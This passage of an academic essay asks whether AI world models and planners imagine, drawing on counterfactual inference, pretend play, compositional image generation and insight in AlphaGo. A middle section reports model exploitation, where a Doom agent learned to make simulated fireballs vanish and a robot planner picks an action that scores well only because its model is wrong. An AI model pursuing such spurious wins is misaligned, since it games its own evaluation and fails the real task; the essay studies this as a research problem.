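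In the cup example, this gives 1/6, the same answer as shared luck, because the model has a property that Oberst and Sontag call *counterfactual stability*. A different outcome can replace the actual one only if the new action makes it more likely relative to the actual one. Slow pushes make survival more likely, so a cup that fell might have survived a slow push, but a cup that survived would not have fallen with one. With more than two outcomes, the property also rules out some strange answers. For example, if slow pushes left the chance of a crack unchanged and made a chip less likely, a cup that cracked could not have been chipped instead. Many people would find this reasonable, but Oberst and Sontag stress that no data could distinguish their model from others with the same probabilities.

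Researchers tested the counterfactual method on simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They used the records of 1,000 simulated patients to train a treatment policy that had no access to blood glucose or diabetes status. Standard methods rated this policy as better than the one already in use, although it was actually worse. The counterfactual method was just as optimistic on average, but it also produced a prediction for each patient. About 10 percent of the patients had died but, according to these predictions, would probably have lived under the new policy. The full record of one such patient showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low. The prediction for that patient was wrong, but it was specific enough for a doctor to check against the record.

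### What a language model would have written

Language models choose each token partly at random, so researchers can use the same method to ask what a model would have written if it had been different. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) used GPT2-XL, a small OpenAI model, and a copy edited to place the Louvre in Rome. For each of 75 sentences about the Louvre in Paris, they inferred random noise that could have led the original model to produce it, then used that noise to generate text from the edited copy.

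About 55 percent of the new sentences put the Louvre in Rome, and the rest still put it in Paris. Other details changed too, and one sentence moved the museum's founding from 1308 to 1108 and named a pope as its founder. Either the edit affected more than the location, or the model associates Rome with popes strongly enough to change the rest of the sentence. The new sentences show what the model would have written after the edit, rather than how the Louvre's history would have differed.

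*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) argues that keeping the noise fixed for each token ignores meaning, and instead infers the noise behind a more abstract description of what the agent did. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) replays an entire episode to find out what an agent would have done with a different instruction. The system can access the agent's randomness because it comes from the model, but it has to estimate the hidden conditions in the environment.

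### World models that use the outcome

The developers of Vista, a driving model that generates video of a drive, wrote that it has a "counterfactual reasoning ability". *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) points out that such models receive only the start of a drive and a new route. If a red car came out of a side street later in the original drive, the model has no information about it and may generate a plausible video without it.

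Zhang and colleagues built 186 test cases in a driving simulator, where they could replay the same events with the test vehicle braking or accelerating differently. They scored each generated video by its similarity to two replays, with 0 for matching a replay in which the event never happened and 1 for matching the true counterfactual. Vista scored 0.38 and a second model, DrivingWorld, scored 0.31. The researchers then used the recording of what happened to build a rough three-dimensional scene, redrew it from the vehicle's new position, and had the models fill in the gaps. This raised the scores to 0.70 and 0.67 without retraining.

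Nearly all of the improvement came from redrawing the recorded scene, which alone raised Vista's score to 0.68. The world model mainly made the result look better. The test also covered only one second after the change, and the other vehicles followed a script, so their drivers could not brake in response.

*Counterfactual World Models* uses the outcome in a simpler way. If an agent took action a and ended up in state z′, the estimate for another action, b, is

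ẑ′(b) = z′ + μ(b) − μ(a),

where μ is the ordinary model's average prediction for an action. Suppose the model expects a boat to travel 10 metres north, but a hidden current also carries it 2 metres east. If the model expects a different heading to take the boat 10 metres west, the estimate for that heading is 8 metres west. The formula takes the current's effect from the outcome and the heading's effect from the model.

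This works if the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces over a short enough time, because their combined effect is then close to the sum of their separate effects. In four simulated environments, the method explained 86 to 96 percent of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes, compared with 38 to 46 percent for the same models without it. The researchers also used the method to find, after the event, an action that would have reached a goal. It succeeded in 35 to 69 percent of cases, while a planner with a perfect simulator but no knowledge of the outcome succeeded in 14 to 23 percent. Knowing what had happened helped more than having a perfect simulator, but this knowledge comes too late for the original choice and can help with the next one only if the current persists.

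The formula fails when outcomes change abruptly, as when a cup goes over an edge. With the cup's returns, it gives −20 + 6.5 − 1 = −14.5 for slow pushing after the fall, but the true expected return is between 3 and 8. The formula also fails when a disturbance, such as a worn motor, changes the strength of the action.

*WhatIf* likewise adds a predicted difference to the observed outcome, but it also tries to infer the mass, friction and contacts involved. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) argues that without this kind of inference, a supposedly counterfactual rollout is "only conditional generation with causal language attached".

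### Regret, blame and tomorrow's trip

In *Imagination Machines*, Mahadevan (2018) calls reasoning about counterfactuals a hallmark of imagination, but also quotes a much broader definition of imagination as the capacity to mentally transcend "time, place, and/or circumstance". Someone who imagines tomorrow's train journey goes beyond the present without changing anything that has happened. The journey hasn't happened yet, so there are no hidden circumstances to infer from it. This person still seems clearly to be imagining, so imagination probably doesn't require reasoning about how past events could have gone differently.

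When Alice regrets her choice of job, by contrast, she compares it with the job she would have had at the other company, with its actual managers and working conditions. How people in such jobs fare on average is relevant, but it isn't what she regrets missing. Blaming someone for causing harm also requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened on that occasion, but blaming someone for a bad decision may not. The fast push was a poor choice even when the cup survived, because its expected return was lower, and an ordinary world model is enough to show this.

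People cannot observe what would have happened either. Someone who says "I should have pushed it slowly" assumes something about how luck works, usually without noticing. Pearl acknowledges that the evidence is mixed on whether people reason as the three-step theory describes. So it would be unfair to deny that a machine can imagine what might have been just because it relies on an assumption it cannot test. But most world models make no such assumption and have no step in which to use one. If the robot runs its model again from the moment before the fast push, it will still estimate 6.5 for slow pushing, as though the cup had never fallen.

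## How simulated events are kept apart from real ones

A robot that has simulated a cup breaking should not start sweeping the floor as if it had really broken. On many accounts, attitude imagining differs from belief because it keeps simulated events separate from real ones. Pretend play shows that children can do this from an early age.

### Pretend tea and dry tables

In Alan Leslie's tea-party experiment, every cup was really empty, but within the game the children treated only the tipped one as empty. They correctly believed that this cup was empty, and they also imagined it was empty because its pretend tea had spilled. The belief and the imagining have the same content, so something else must distinguish them. Van Leeuwen notes in *Pennywise Parsimony* that a person can believe and imagine the same thing at once and still have two different attitudes to it.

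In a 2003 paper, the philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler used the term *quarantining* for not treating imagined events as facts about the actual world. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, children who spill pretend tea do not expect the real table to be wet, and a person who imagines winning the lottery does not expect a million dollars in her bank account. Gendler calls failures of quarantining *contagion*. For example, someone who imagines a monster in a closet may hesitate to open the door even though she does not believe anything is inside.

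Completely quarantining simulated events would make imagination useless for planning, because a simulated fall has to influence what the robot does. The robot should form a conditional belief, such as "if I push fast, the cup will fall with probability 0.3", rather than the belief that the cup has fallen.

### Separate records in a planner

When a robot plans at decision time, its program copies the latent state that represents the robot's current situation, runs the copy forward through the world model, and stores the results separately, in a list or a search tree. The program typically erases these results once it has chosen an action. It updates the original state only after the robot has acted and the encoder has processed a new camera image. Similarly, during training, Dreamer stores its real experience, trains its world model only on that experience, and discards the simulated steps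 after the actor and critic have learned from them.

According to Van Leeuwen, a system capable of attitude imagining must let its imaginings guide action only in restricted settings, and its inferences from them must leave its beliefs largely unchanged. The planner roughly meets these requirements. A simulated fall affects the next simulated step and the choice of push, but not the record of where the cup is.

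However, the program around the networks keeps simulated states apart from real ones, and nothing in a simulated state identifies it as simulated. If a programmer forgot to copy the current state, the rollout would overwrite it. After simulating the cup's fall, the robot would act as if the cup were on the floor, at least until the next camera image, and its networks could not detect the mistake. Dreamer's training makes detection harder, because its dynamics loss makes the predictor's states resemble the encoder's.

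The robot could have attitudes to simulation and fact even though its designers set up the separation between them. Children did not design their own capacity for quarantining either, so its origin can't be what matters. Langland-Hassan's *Imaginative Attitudes* roughly defines an attitude as the part of a mental state's typical role that its content does not explain. By this definition, an observed fall and a simulated fall involve different attitudes even if their codes are identical, because the observed fall ends the task while the simulated one leads the robot to push more gently.

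This attitude is very limited, though, and it belongs to the whole program rather than to the network that produces the states. A child can stop pretending and point out that the cup was empty all along, but the planner has no operation for checking whether a state came from the camera or from the model. The imagination-augmented agent of 2017 came a little closer, because it received the real image and the rollouts as separate inputs and learned to rely less on bad rollouts.

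People don't seem to have such separate records. In *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked for a faint pattern in visual noise while also imagining a pattern. When people vividly imagined the pattern they were looking for, they were more likely to report that it was really there, even when it was not. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, predicted these reports whether or not there was a real pattern. The researchers propose that the brain combines imagined and perceived signals, and that people judge something to be real when the combined signal is strong enough.

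In 1910 the psychologist Cheves Perky reported the opposite confusion, in which people could mistake faint projected pictures for their own mental images. Langland-Hassan is cautious about this result because the illusion took great care to set up and a wobble of the projector was enough to end it. There have also been few if any replications, and in the closest one the experimenter had to give people a placebo that would supposedly relax them.

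If Dijkstra and colleagues are right, people judge where an experience came from partly by its strength and sometimes get it wrong, so imagining can't require perfect separation of imagined events from real ones. A planner does not need to judge, because its program tracks where each state is stored. This better separation is not evidence that the planner imagines, since a spreadsheet with one column for sales and another for forecasts keeps them apart just as reliably.

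### Winning only in the simulation

Keeping good records does not protect a planner from a bad model. Suppose the cup robot has a third option, a quick flick that it has never tried. Its world model wrongly predicts that a flick always gets the cup to the tray, for 10 points. The planner compares this with 6.5 for two slow pushes and chooses the flick. If flicks actually fail nine times in ten, the true value is

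0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 20 = −17.

This is *model exploitation*, a planner's tendency to choose actions that look good only because the world model is wrong about them. Even rare errors can cause it, because the planner searches for the highest predicted score. Suppose there are 100 untried actions, all as bad as the flick, and the model independently has a 1 percent chance of mistaking each one for a certain success. The chance that it makes at least one such mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A planner that checks every action will find any such mistake, so a more thorough search can lead to a worse choice.

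David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem when they trained agents to dodge fireballs inside a learned simulation of *Doom*. *World Models* describes an early agent that learned to move in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving. This did not work in the actual game. The agent could find such flaws more easily because it could read the world model's hidden states, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to having access to a game engine's internal memory.

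Ha and Schmidhuber addressed this by making the simulation less predictable. The world model gives probabilities for several possible next states, such as one in which a monster fires and one in which it does not. A setting called the *temperature* controls how randomly the simulation chooses among them. They trained agents at five temperatures and measured how many time steps the agents survived, up to 2,100. An average of 750 steps counted as solving the task.

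| Temperature | Average score in the simulation | Average score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random averaged 210 in the actual game, so the agents with nearly perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. The agent that made fireballs vanish was exploiting a flaw in its world model, but at the lowest temperature the agent didn't need to exploit anything. The simulated monsters never fired, whatever it did, so it had no danger to learn from.

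The simulated scores fall as the temperature rises, but scores in the actual game peak at a temperature of 1.15, so researchers also can't identify the best temperature from the simulated scores.

Raising the temperature adds randomness even where the model is already right. For a choice among distinct outcomes, a temperature of τ replaces each probability p with p^(1/τ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. At a temperature of 2, the predicted value of the slow pushes drops from 6.5 to about 2.4, while the flick's stays at 10 because an outcome with probability 1 keeps that probability at any temperature. In this example, the supposed remedy makes the bad action look even better by comparison.

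Uncertainty penalties are better targeted. Tianhe Yu and colleagues used one in *MOPO* (2020), a method for learning from recorded experience without further practice in the real environment. In general form, the agent trains on

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. One common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several copies of the world model and measure how much they disagree. Suppose the copies predict 9 points on average for the flick, with a spread of 5, and 6.5 for the slow pushes, with a spread of 0.2. If λ is 1, the flick scores 4 and the slow pushes score 6.3, so the robot makes the safer choice.

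This fails if all the copies make the same mistake, which can happen because they usually learn from the same data. A penalty can also discourage the robot from trying a new action that would have worked. *World Models* similarly says that PILCO, an earlier system with uncertainty estimates, reduced the problem but did not fully solve it. An agent that can keep practising can also correct its model by trying the flick and breaking a cup.

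The robot's mistake in flicking the cup is the false conditional "if I flick the cup, it will reach the tray". Its record still correctly shows the cup where it was, so the flick is not strictly a failure of quarantining.

Background planning comes closer to contagion. A Dyna agent updates its table of values in the same way after real and simulated pushes, and the table does not record which kind of push led to an update. A single simulated fall can make the robot less likely to push fast later, much as imagining a monster can make someone reluctant to open a closet. Dyna runs simulations solely to change later behavior in this way, whereas the person's reluctance is a lapse, since she does not believe in the monster.

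### Whether a rollout is only a conditional belief

The planner's reliance on conditionals also supports an objection to calling it imaginative. Many philosophers hold that belief aims at truth and imagination does not. A world model is trained to make accurate predictions, so a rollout of the fast push looks like a belief about what would happen if the robot pushed fast. People have such beliefs about tides and train times, and can often use them without imagining anything.

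One reply is that a rollout is a conditional belief but can still be a case of imagining. In *Explaining Imagination*, Langland-Hassan (2020) defines attitude imagining as "rich, elaborated, epistemically safe thought" about what is possible, fictional or unreal. He argues that it consists of beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states, in combinations that vary by case, and is not a separate kind of mental state.

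An obvious difficulty is that someone can imagine it is raining while believing it is dry. Langland-Hassan answers that the belief involved can differ in content from the imagining. Suspecting that it is raining, for example, is plausibly just believing that rain is somewhat likely. Similarly, an uncle who pretends that a mud pie is delicious does not believe that it is. He believes he is playing a game in which he should act as if it were, so he says "tasty" but does not take a bite.

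Imagining rain can likewise consist in judging that if it were raining, the streets would be getting wet and people would be taking out umbrellas. Langland-Hassan uses this example in *Replies to Hill, Kim, Tuna, and Van Leeuwen* to explain the term "epistemically safe". The judgment could be mistaken, but not merely because it is dry outside. Similarly, the robot makes no mistake by simulating a cup on the tray while the real cup is at the other end of the table. In the case of the flick, it is mistaken about what a flick would do.

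On this theory, the planner's need for accuracy does not rule out imagination. Langland-Hassan compares his project to writing recipes, and suggests that if they work, people already have "an inkling" of how to make something with an imagination. But the recipes require beliefs, so the robot would count as imagining only if its stored predictions were beliefs, and the theory leaves open whether they are.

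Critics doubt that the reduction works for people. Strohminger (2020), in *Book Symposium*, discusses a shepherd who concludes that if his sheep have escaped, they have gone down to the river. On Langland-Hassan's account, the shepherd asks himself where escaped sheep would go, recalls their habits, and infers the conditional without having to represent the sheep as having escaped. Strohminger finds it more plausible that he supposes they have escaped and then reasons as he would if he believed it. This uses the process he already has for updating his beliefs, whereas Langland-Hassan seems to need an extra rule for reaching conditionals directly. Langland-Hassan replies that both kinds of inference follow the same principle of expecting unobserved cases to resemble observed ones.

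Whichever of them is right about shepherds, Dreamer works the way Strohminger describes. It produces a state that represents the cup as on the floor, and it uses the same function to update its memory after real and simulated pushes. The conditional is only something the agent can learn from this process. The objection therefore confuses a rollout with the conclusion drawn from it. Even if the conclusion is a belief, the simulated fall that led to it might not be one.

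Van Leeuwen thinks that Langland-Hassan leaves out mental play, in which a person holds an idea in mind without yet being committed to its truth, possibility or usefulness. He also argues that beliefs about possibilities can be mistaken in a way that imagining cannot. If unicorns are impossible, someone who believes that there could be one in the garden is wrong, but someone who merely imagines one there is not. Langland-Hassan accepts that his theory leaves some risk of error, and adds that the imagining includes the thoughts leading up to a judgment as well as the judgment itself.

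Chasid, in *On the Irreducibility of Attitudinal Imagining*, argues that imaginings that come to mind unprompted, such as that two dice are chatting or that a week in Fiji lasts five days, are not beliefs. Beliefs can be mistaken, rest on reasons or evidence, and cause some tension when they conflict with other beliefs. People can also normally report what they have judged to be true. Chasid argues that these imaginings have none of these features. Wiltsher (2020), in *Book Symposium*, accepts that imagination can be informatively reduced to simpler states, but doubts that "imagination" belongs to the everyday theory people use to explain behaviour, as "belief" and "desire" do.

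Rollouts have little in common with Chasid's examples. A rollout can be right or wrong, it depends on evidence from earlier pushes, and in an agent that keeps learning, a conflict with observation leads to a correction. The planner's simulations are therefore the kind of case where Langland-Hassan's theory is most convincing. The planner is a poor candidate for imagination if all imagining is modeled on chatting dice, but a much better one if planning a route home can also be imagining.

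Kind (2016) argues in *Imagining Under Constraints* that people can imagine what they like but can also restrict their imaginings in light of the facts, and that this restriction is how they learn from imagining. This reply doesn't depend on reducing imagination to belief. Gan sets out Kind's two constraints. The *reality constraint* requires the imagined situation to match the world, and the *change constraint* requires it to develop realistically. The simulated flick meets the reality constraint because it begins from an accurate record of the cup and the table, but it breaks the change constraint because the cup lands on the tray far too often.

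Stuart (2020) objects in *Productive Anarchy of Scientific Imagination* that any such set of constraints will rule out too much or too little. A robot restricted to well-tested pushes would avoid the flick but miss any better technique it had never tried. The planner also differs from Kind's imaginer, who could have imagined something wilder and chose not to. The robot's designers trained the constraints into its model, and the robot cannot decide to relax them for fun. Kind's argument shows that imagining can aim at accuracy, but it does not show that every accurate simulation is an imagining.

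### One simulation or several possibilities

A planner can keep a simulation separate from its record of the present and still treat the simulation as a fact about the future. Brian Leahy and Susan Carey describe a similar pattern in young children in *The Acquisition of Modal Concepts* (2020). In an experiment they discuss, by Jonathan Redshaw and Thomas Suddendorf, an object drops into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y and may come out of either exit. Most four-year-olds hold a hand under each exit, while two-year-olds and apes usually cover only one.

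Leahy and Carey suggest that a two-year-old simulates the drop once, imagines the object coming out on the left, for example, and takes this as what will happen rather than as one of several possibilities. They call this a *minimal* representation of possibility. A *modal* representation marks the outcome as merely possible, so the child can also keep the other outcome in mind.

A planner that samples rollouts can behave like either age group, depending on how many it samples. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for catching the object and loses 0.1 for using its second hand. Its true average score is 0.5 for covering one exit and 0.9 for covering both. If the robot simulates each option once, it will use a single hand whenever either one-handed rollout succeeds, which happens three times in four. If it simulates each option a hundred times and averages the results, it will almost always use both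 hands.

More simulation doesn't help if the model allows only one outcome for each action. The original MuZero has this limitation. Its tree search considers many possible moves, but each move leads to a single next state. If its model predicts that the object will come out on the left, searching longer will not reveal that it could come out of the other exit. DeepMind's later Stochastic MuZero added branches for chance events.

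Even the robot that covers both exits may not have a modal representation in Leahy and Carey's sense. It averages a hundred rollouts into one number, which is the same for a certain 0.9 points as for a gamble worth 0.9 on average. The list of rollouts briefly contains the separate outcomes, but the robot uses them only to calculate the average. A distribution model does better because it explicitly gives each exit a probability of one half. But a four-year-old can also use the two possibilities in other ways, for example to work out that if the object did not come out on the left, it must be on the right. To do the same, the planner would need a way to reason with the outcomes after scoring them.

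## Whether simulation can go beyond past experience

The cup robot's world model was badly wrong about the flick because the robot had never tried one. But people are often called imaginative for coming up with things nobody has experienced. If a learned simulator can only replay familiar events, it lacks something many would consider central to imagination.

### Hume's golden city

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought that imagination makes new ideas by recombining material from past experience. Someone who has seen gold, rubies and a city can picture the New Jerusalem of the Bible, with golden streets and ruby walls. Hume allowed one small exception, which was that a person who had seen every shade of blue but one could perhaps imagine the missing shade.

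Hume, an empiricist, traced all ideas back to experience and explained thinking by a few principles of association. Association can explain why a bell makes someone think of food, but not how anyone imagines a golden city. Hume attributed this to the imagination, which he said worked as if by magic. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called this cheating. In 2003 Fodor listed four abilities that he thought empiricists could not explain: producing an example of a general category, fusing simple ideas into new ones, using simulated experience to decide what to do in a new situation, and distinguishing causal relations between thoughts from relations of meaning.

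In *The Debate over Deep Learning Needs More Imagination*, Buckner argues that neural networks can supply the missing mechanism. A *generative adversarial network* consists of two networks trained against each other, one that produces images and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones. After training, the first network can turn a compact code into a convincing picture of a cat that does not exist. Changing the code gradually in one direction can rotate an object through angles absent from the training images, much as Hume's observer fills in the missing blue. Adding codes together can combine features. Buckner entered a description of the New Jerusalem into such a system, and it produced a dreamlike but recognisable picture.

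Buckner cites the imagination-augmented agents of 2017 as an example of decision-making in new situations. Those agents solved unfamiliar Sokoban puzzles, although every puzzle followed the same rules. In *Deeply Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) makes a similar case for other faculties that empiricists relied on, such as memory and attention.

### Cubes behind cylinders

Weiskopf (2025), in *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver*, replies that Buckner's networks do not solve Fodor's problems, one of which is how a history of hearing bells before meals affects what someone thinks on hearing a bell now. A network's ability to draw a bell on request does not explain this. That seems right about image generators, but a world model does better, because training stores the effects of past sequences in its weights, which then determine the state it predicts next.

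Weiskopf's other objection, which rests on experiments, is that the networks combine ideas badly. Several of the experiments involve CLIP, a network that measures how well a caption fits an image and is part of some image generators. Lewis, Nayak and colleagues found that CLIP scored above 92 percent on single descriptions such as "red cube", 31.4 percent on unfamiliar combinations of two objects such as "red cube and blue sphere", and zero on unfamiliar relations such as "cube behind cylinder". Zhang and Lewis then trained versions of CLIP on a world with only three shapes and four spatial relations. Some versions scored perfectly on the training examples but zero on new ones.

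Conwell and Ullman tested DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator from 2022, on prompts that described a relation between two things. On average, people judged that the picture matched the prompt only 22.2 percent of the time. The system did better with a child touching a bowl than with a monkey touching an iguana, which suggests that it relied more on familiar scenes than on the meaning of "touching".

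Image generators have since improved a great deal. *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) repeated Conwell and Ullman's test with DALL-E 3. For relations such as "on", "near" and "in", agreement rose from under 40 percent to over 80 percent. In *GenEval 2* (2025), Kamath, Chang and colleagues asked people to judge images made for an older test of simple combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 96.7 percent right when another model first expanded the prompts.

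Kamath and colleagues also wrote harder prompts with three to ten elements, such as "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". The best model got every element right for only 35.8 percent of these prompts. Even a model that usually gets each element right can score this low. If it got each of ten elements right 90 percent of the time, independently, it would get all ten right only about 35 percent of the time (0.9¹⁰). But the models had more trouble with spatial relations, verbs and counting than with other elements, so Weiskopf's complaint about relations is still partly justified.

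The elements also interfere with one another. *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) describes models that get a layout right but miscount the objects, or that leave out something the prompt forbids but also lose wanted parts of the scene. It proposes dividing a model's success rate on a joint prompt by the product of its success rates on the separate requirements. A result below 1 means that the model fails more often on the combination than its separate success rates would predict if the requirements did not affect each other.

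*Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) reported that a new way to feed text into the open model Qwen-Image raised its score on prompts with several relations from 80.0 to 87.7 under the same grading. GPT-Image-1 has a published score of 72.7 on the same test, but that score comes from a different grading run.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests the newest systems on 801 prompts chosen for their difficulty. One asks for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, met every requirement for 23.9 percent of the prompts. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew its pictures by writing programs, did so for 40.5 percent, though its pictures were less attractive. These scores therefore do not measure how often the models fail at ordinary requests.

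Both sides of the old dispute can cite GPT-6 Astra's lead as evidence. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought needs structured symbols, which a drawing program has. It can specify the sun's position and calculate the needle's angle from it. But a neural network wrote the program, so Buckner can argue that the structure came from learning. Fodor's defenders can still argue that the structure explains the lead.

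Weiskopf also raises an objection that better scores don't resolve. If a network is to explain human imagination, its training should resemble human experience, and no child sees as many captioned pictures as these systems are trained on. This counts against Buckner's account of people, but it matters much less to whether a machine can represent a combination that was not in its training data, which current image generators plainly can, though not reliably.

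### Familiar parts in new arrangements

A world model has to predict what an action will do in an unfamiliar scene, as well as produce the scene. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested such predictions using world models trained on recordings of expert behaviour, such as a small agent pushing a T-shaped block to a target. It gave each model a new goal in the same environment, such as moving around without touching the block. The physics stayed the same, and every position and action was familiar by itself, but the combinations were rare or absent in the recordings.

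For each model, the same planner searched for actions that the model predicted would reach the goal. The researchers gave one system the exact positions of everything, so it did not have to interpret images. The table shows how often the plans succeeded.

| World model | Push block (trained) | Avoid block (new) | Insert peg (trained) | Extract peg (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 85% | 27% | 27% | 6% |
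| DINO-WM | 74% | 11% | 35% | 11% |
| Sensorimotor World Model | 85% | 85% | 70% | 24% |
| Predictor given exact positions | 93% | 100% | 74% | 17% |

Avoiding the block should be easier than pushing it, and it was for the system with exact positions. LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, which work from images, mostly failed, so the problem was probably how they represented the unfamiliar scenes. Sensorimotor World Model still did well. Its training includes inferring the action between two successive states, so the states must contain information about what actions do.

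All four failed to extract the peg. Giving them exact positions did not help, so the problem was not only in interpreting images. Nam and colleagues suggest that physical contact makes the difference. An action has much the same effect everywhere when an agent moves through empty space, so a model can reuse what it has learned, but when a hand grips a peg inside a slot, the effect of a movement depends on how the hand, peg and slot are arranged.

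The researchers also found signs that models revert to familiar behaviour. Suppose that everyone in the recordings pushed cups slowly near the edge of the table. A model could then predict every recorded outcome near the edge while ignoring the action it receives. In general, it would learn

p(s′ | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) p(s′ | s, a),

the average result of whatever the recorded people, with policy π, tended to do in state s. Asked about a fast push near the edge, it would predict the result of a slow one. Nam and colleagues looked for this by keeping the scene fixed, changing the action, and measuring how much LeWorldModel's internal activity changed. It changed less in places where the experts nearly always did the same thing. Low sensitivity does not prove that a prediction is wrong, since some actions really do make little difference, but the pattern appeared in all four environments they studied.

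Nam and colleagues also prove that recombination can work under favourable conditions. Suppose that what happens to each part of a scene depends on only a few things. The cup's movement depends on the push and the table's surface, but not on where the tray is. Moving the tray then creates a new scene without creating anything new for the part of the model that predicts the cup. If εₖ is the model's largest error for part k on inputs covered by training, the error for the whole scene is at most

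√(ε₁² + ε₂² + … + ε_K²).

If the errors for two parts are 3 and 4 millimetres, the total is at most 5 millimetres, however unfamiliar the arrangement. This limit is close to a mathematical version of Hume's recombination. It assumes that the model has divided the world correctly, which training on expert recordings does not guarantee. It also doesn't cover a table slicker than any in the recordings, because the slickness would be a new input to the part that predicts the cup. A model might handle a degree of slickness between two familiar ones, as with Hume's missing shade of blue, but outside the familiar range the recordings alone don't determine the right answer.

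Some encouraging evidence comes from video. *UniAction* (2026) describes a world model trained on examples that each contained one type of action, such as applying a force, moving the camera or posing a hand. It presents three long videos in which the model combines several types without further training. These show that the model can generate such combinations, but three chosen videos can't show how often it succeeds. Evidence about new sets of objects is also thin. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) notes that world models that represent objects separately have rarely been tested on unseen combinations of objects, although this is where such a design ought to help most.

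### AlphaGo and the crow

Psychologists who study animals have a stricter standard for going beyond experience, called insight. An animal shows insight if it solves a new problem without trial and error. Some ravens, for example, can haul up food on a long string on their first try by pulling, stepping on the slack and pulling again. In *Insightful artificial intelligence*, Halina (2021) applies this standard to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Halina identifies two abilities that researchers often consider critical to insight. The animal must be able to simulate a solution in advance and understand general properties of things, such as weight and rigidity, that apply outside the setting where it learned them.

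Halina argues that AlphaGo can simulate, because its tree search examines moves without having to play them. The search can also explore lines of play that AlphaGo would not have chosen from its training alone. This fits the philosopher Daniel Dennett's description of creatures that test their hypotheses internally before acting on them in the world.

AlphaGo lacks general understanding. Everything it learned concerns standard Go on a 19 × 19 board. A human player can adjust in a moment to Tibetan Go, which gives extra points for holding all four corners, but AlphaGo cannot. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess and shogi as well as Go, but had to train separately for each. Halina still accepts that AlphaGo was creative in another way. It overturned strategies that people had trusted for centuries, such as avoiding the second line of the board, perhaps because it did not share their habits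 of thought.

Newer agents change part of this conclusion. Dreamer uses one set of settings for more than 150 tasks but learns each task from scratch, so it is general only in the way AlphaZero was. A planner with a reusable world model could in principle take on a new goal immediately, as Tibetan Go requires. The *AnyGoal* results show that this works for some goals and fails for others, even when the physics is unchanged.

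It is hard to argue that general language models know only one domain. Anyone can explain the rules of Tibetan Go to one in a sentence. According to Langland-Hassan, GPT-4 could already give plausible explanations in 2023 of why people in unfamiliar stories were behaving irrationally, and GPT-6 Astra can draw compasses, molecules and sheet music. It is doubtful, though, whether these models simulate. Most of the models that Qian and colleagues tested did worse with a perfect simulator than without one.

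Testing a language model for insight also raises a problem that Halina describes in research on crows. Betty, a New Caledonian crow, became famous in 2002 for bending a straight wire into a hook to fetch food, apparently by working out what a hook would do. Researchers later found that these crows make hooked tools in the wild, so she may have been following a natural routine. Language models are trained on so much text that it may include a puzzle the tester has never seen, so a fair test needs a problem whose solution was not in the training data.

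### Marisol's solution

Langland-Hassan offers a way to settle the matter without looking inside the machine. His argument has two premises:

1. All genuinely creative products result from imagination.
2. Some AI systems make, or will soon make, genuinely creative products.

It follows that some AI systems imagine, or soon will. By "creative" he means surprising, valuable and new to whoever or whatever made the product. He supports the first premise by arguing that people understand what makes a product creative better than what makes a thought imaginative, and that they use "imagination" partly as a name for whatever kind of thinking produces creative work. He supports the second with AlphaGo and with a study in which GPT-4 took a standard test of creative thinking. The best of GPT-4's eight sessions matched or beat the best of 24 undergraduates on every task.

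Amy Kind's character Marisol is a counterexample to the first premise. Marisol solves a difficult mathematical problem by applying learned rules in an unusual way. The steps seem natural and even automatic to her. She never pauses to consider what to do next, and she pictures nothing. Kind concludes that the solution can be creative even though Marisol need not have used her imagination.

Langland-Hassan answers that imagining requires none of these missing features. Many philosophers accept that people can imagine without mental images. Artists often report that their best ideas come to them without effort. The songwriter Paul Simon, for example, says he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say. If automatic thinking could not be imagining, artists like Simon would not be imagining during some of their most creative work.

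This removes the obvious reasons for denying that Marisol imagined, but any reason for thinking that she did has to come from the first premise, which is the claim in dispute. A similar case could arise with AlphaGo, whose policy network is a strong player even without the tree search and beat an advanced amateur program in 85 percent of games. Suppose that this network, running alone, produced a brilliant new move. Like Marisol, it would have reached a creative result without simulation. The network would have imagined according to Langland-Hassan's premise, but by Halina's standard it would have built no mental scenario.

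The premise therefore uses "imagination" to mean whatever produces creative work. Constructive imagining, which means putting together a scene or event, is a narrower idea. A creative product is weak evidence for it, and a dull product doesn't count against it. The cup robot simulated the two slow pushes it chose, even though that choice would surprise nobody.

### Imagining without a practical purpose

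In *Introduction*, Kind and Kung (2016) ask how one mental power can both free people from the world as it is and inform them about it. In 3:16 AM's *The Compatibilist Imagination*, Kind's examples of transcendent imagining are pretending, daydreaming, making art and reading a novel. The instructive uses include planning and trying to understand someone else.

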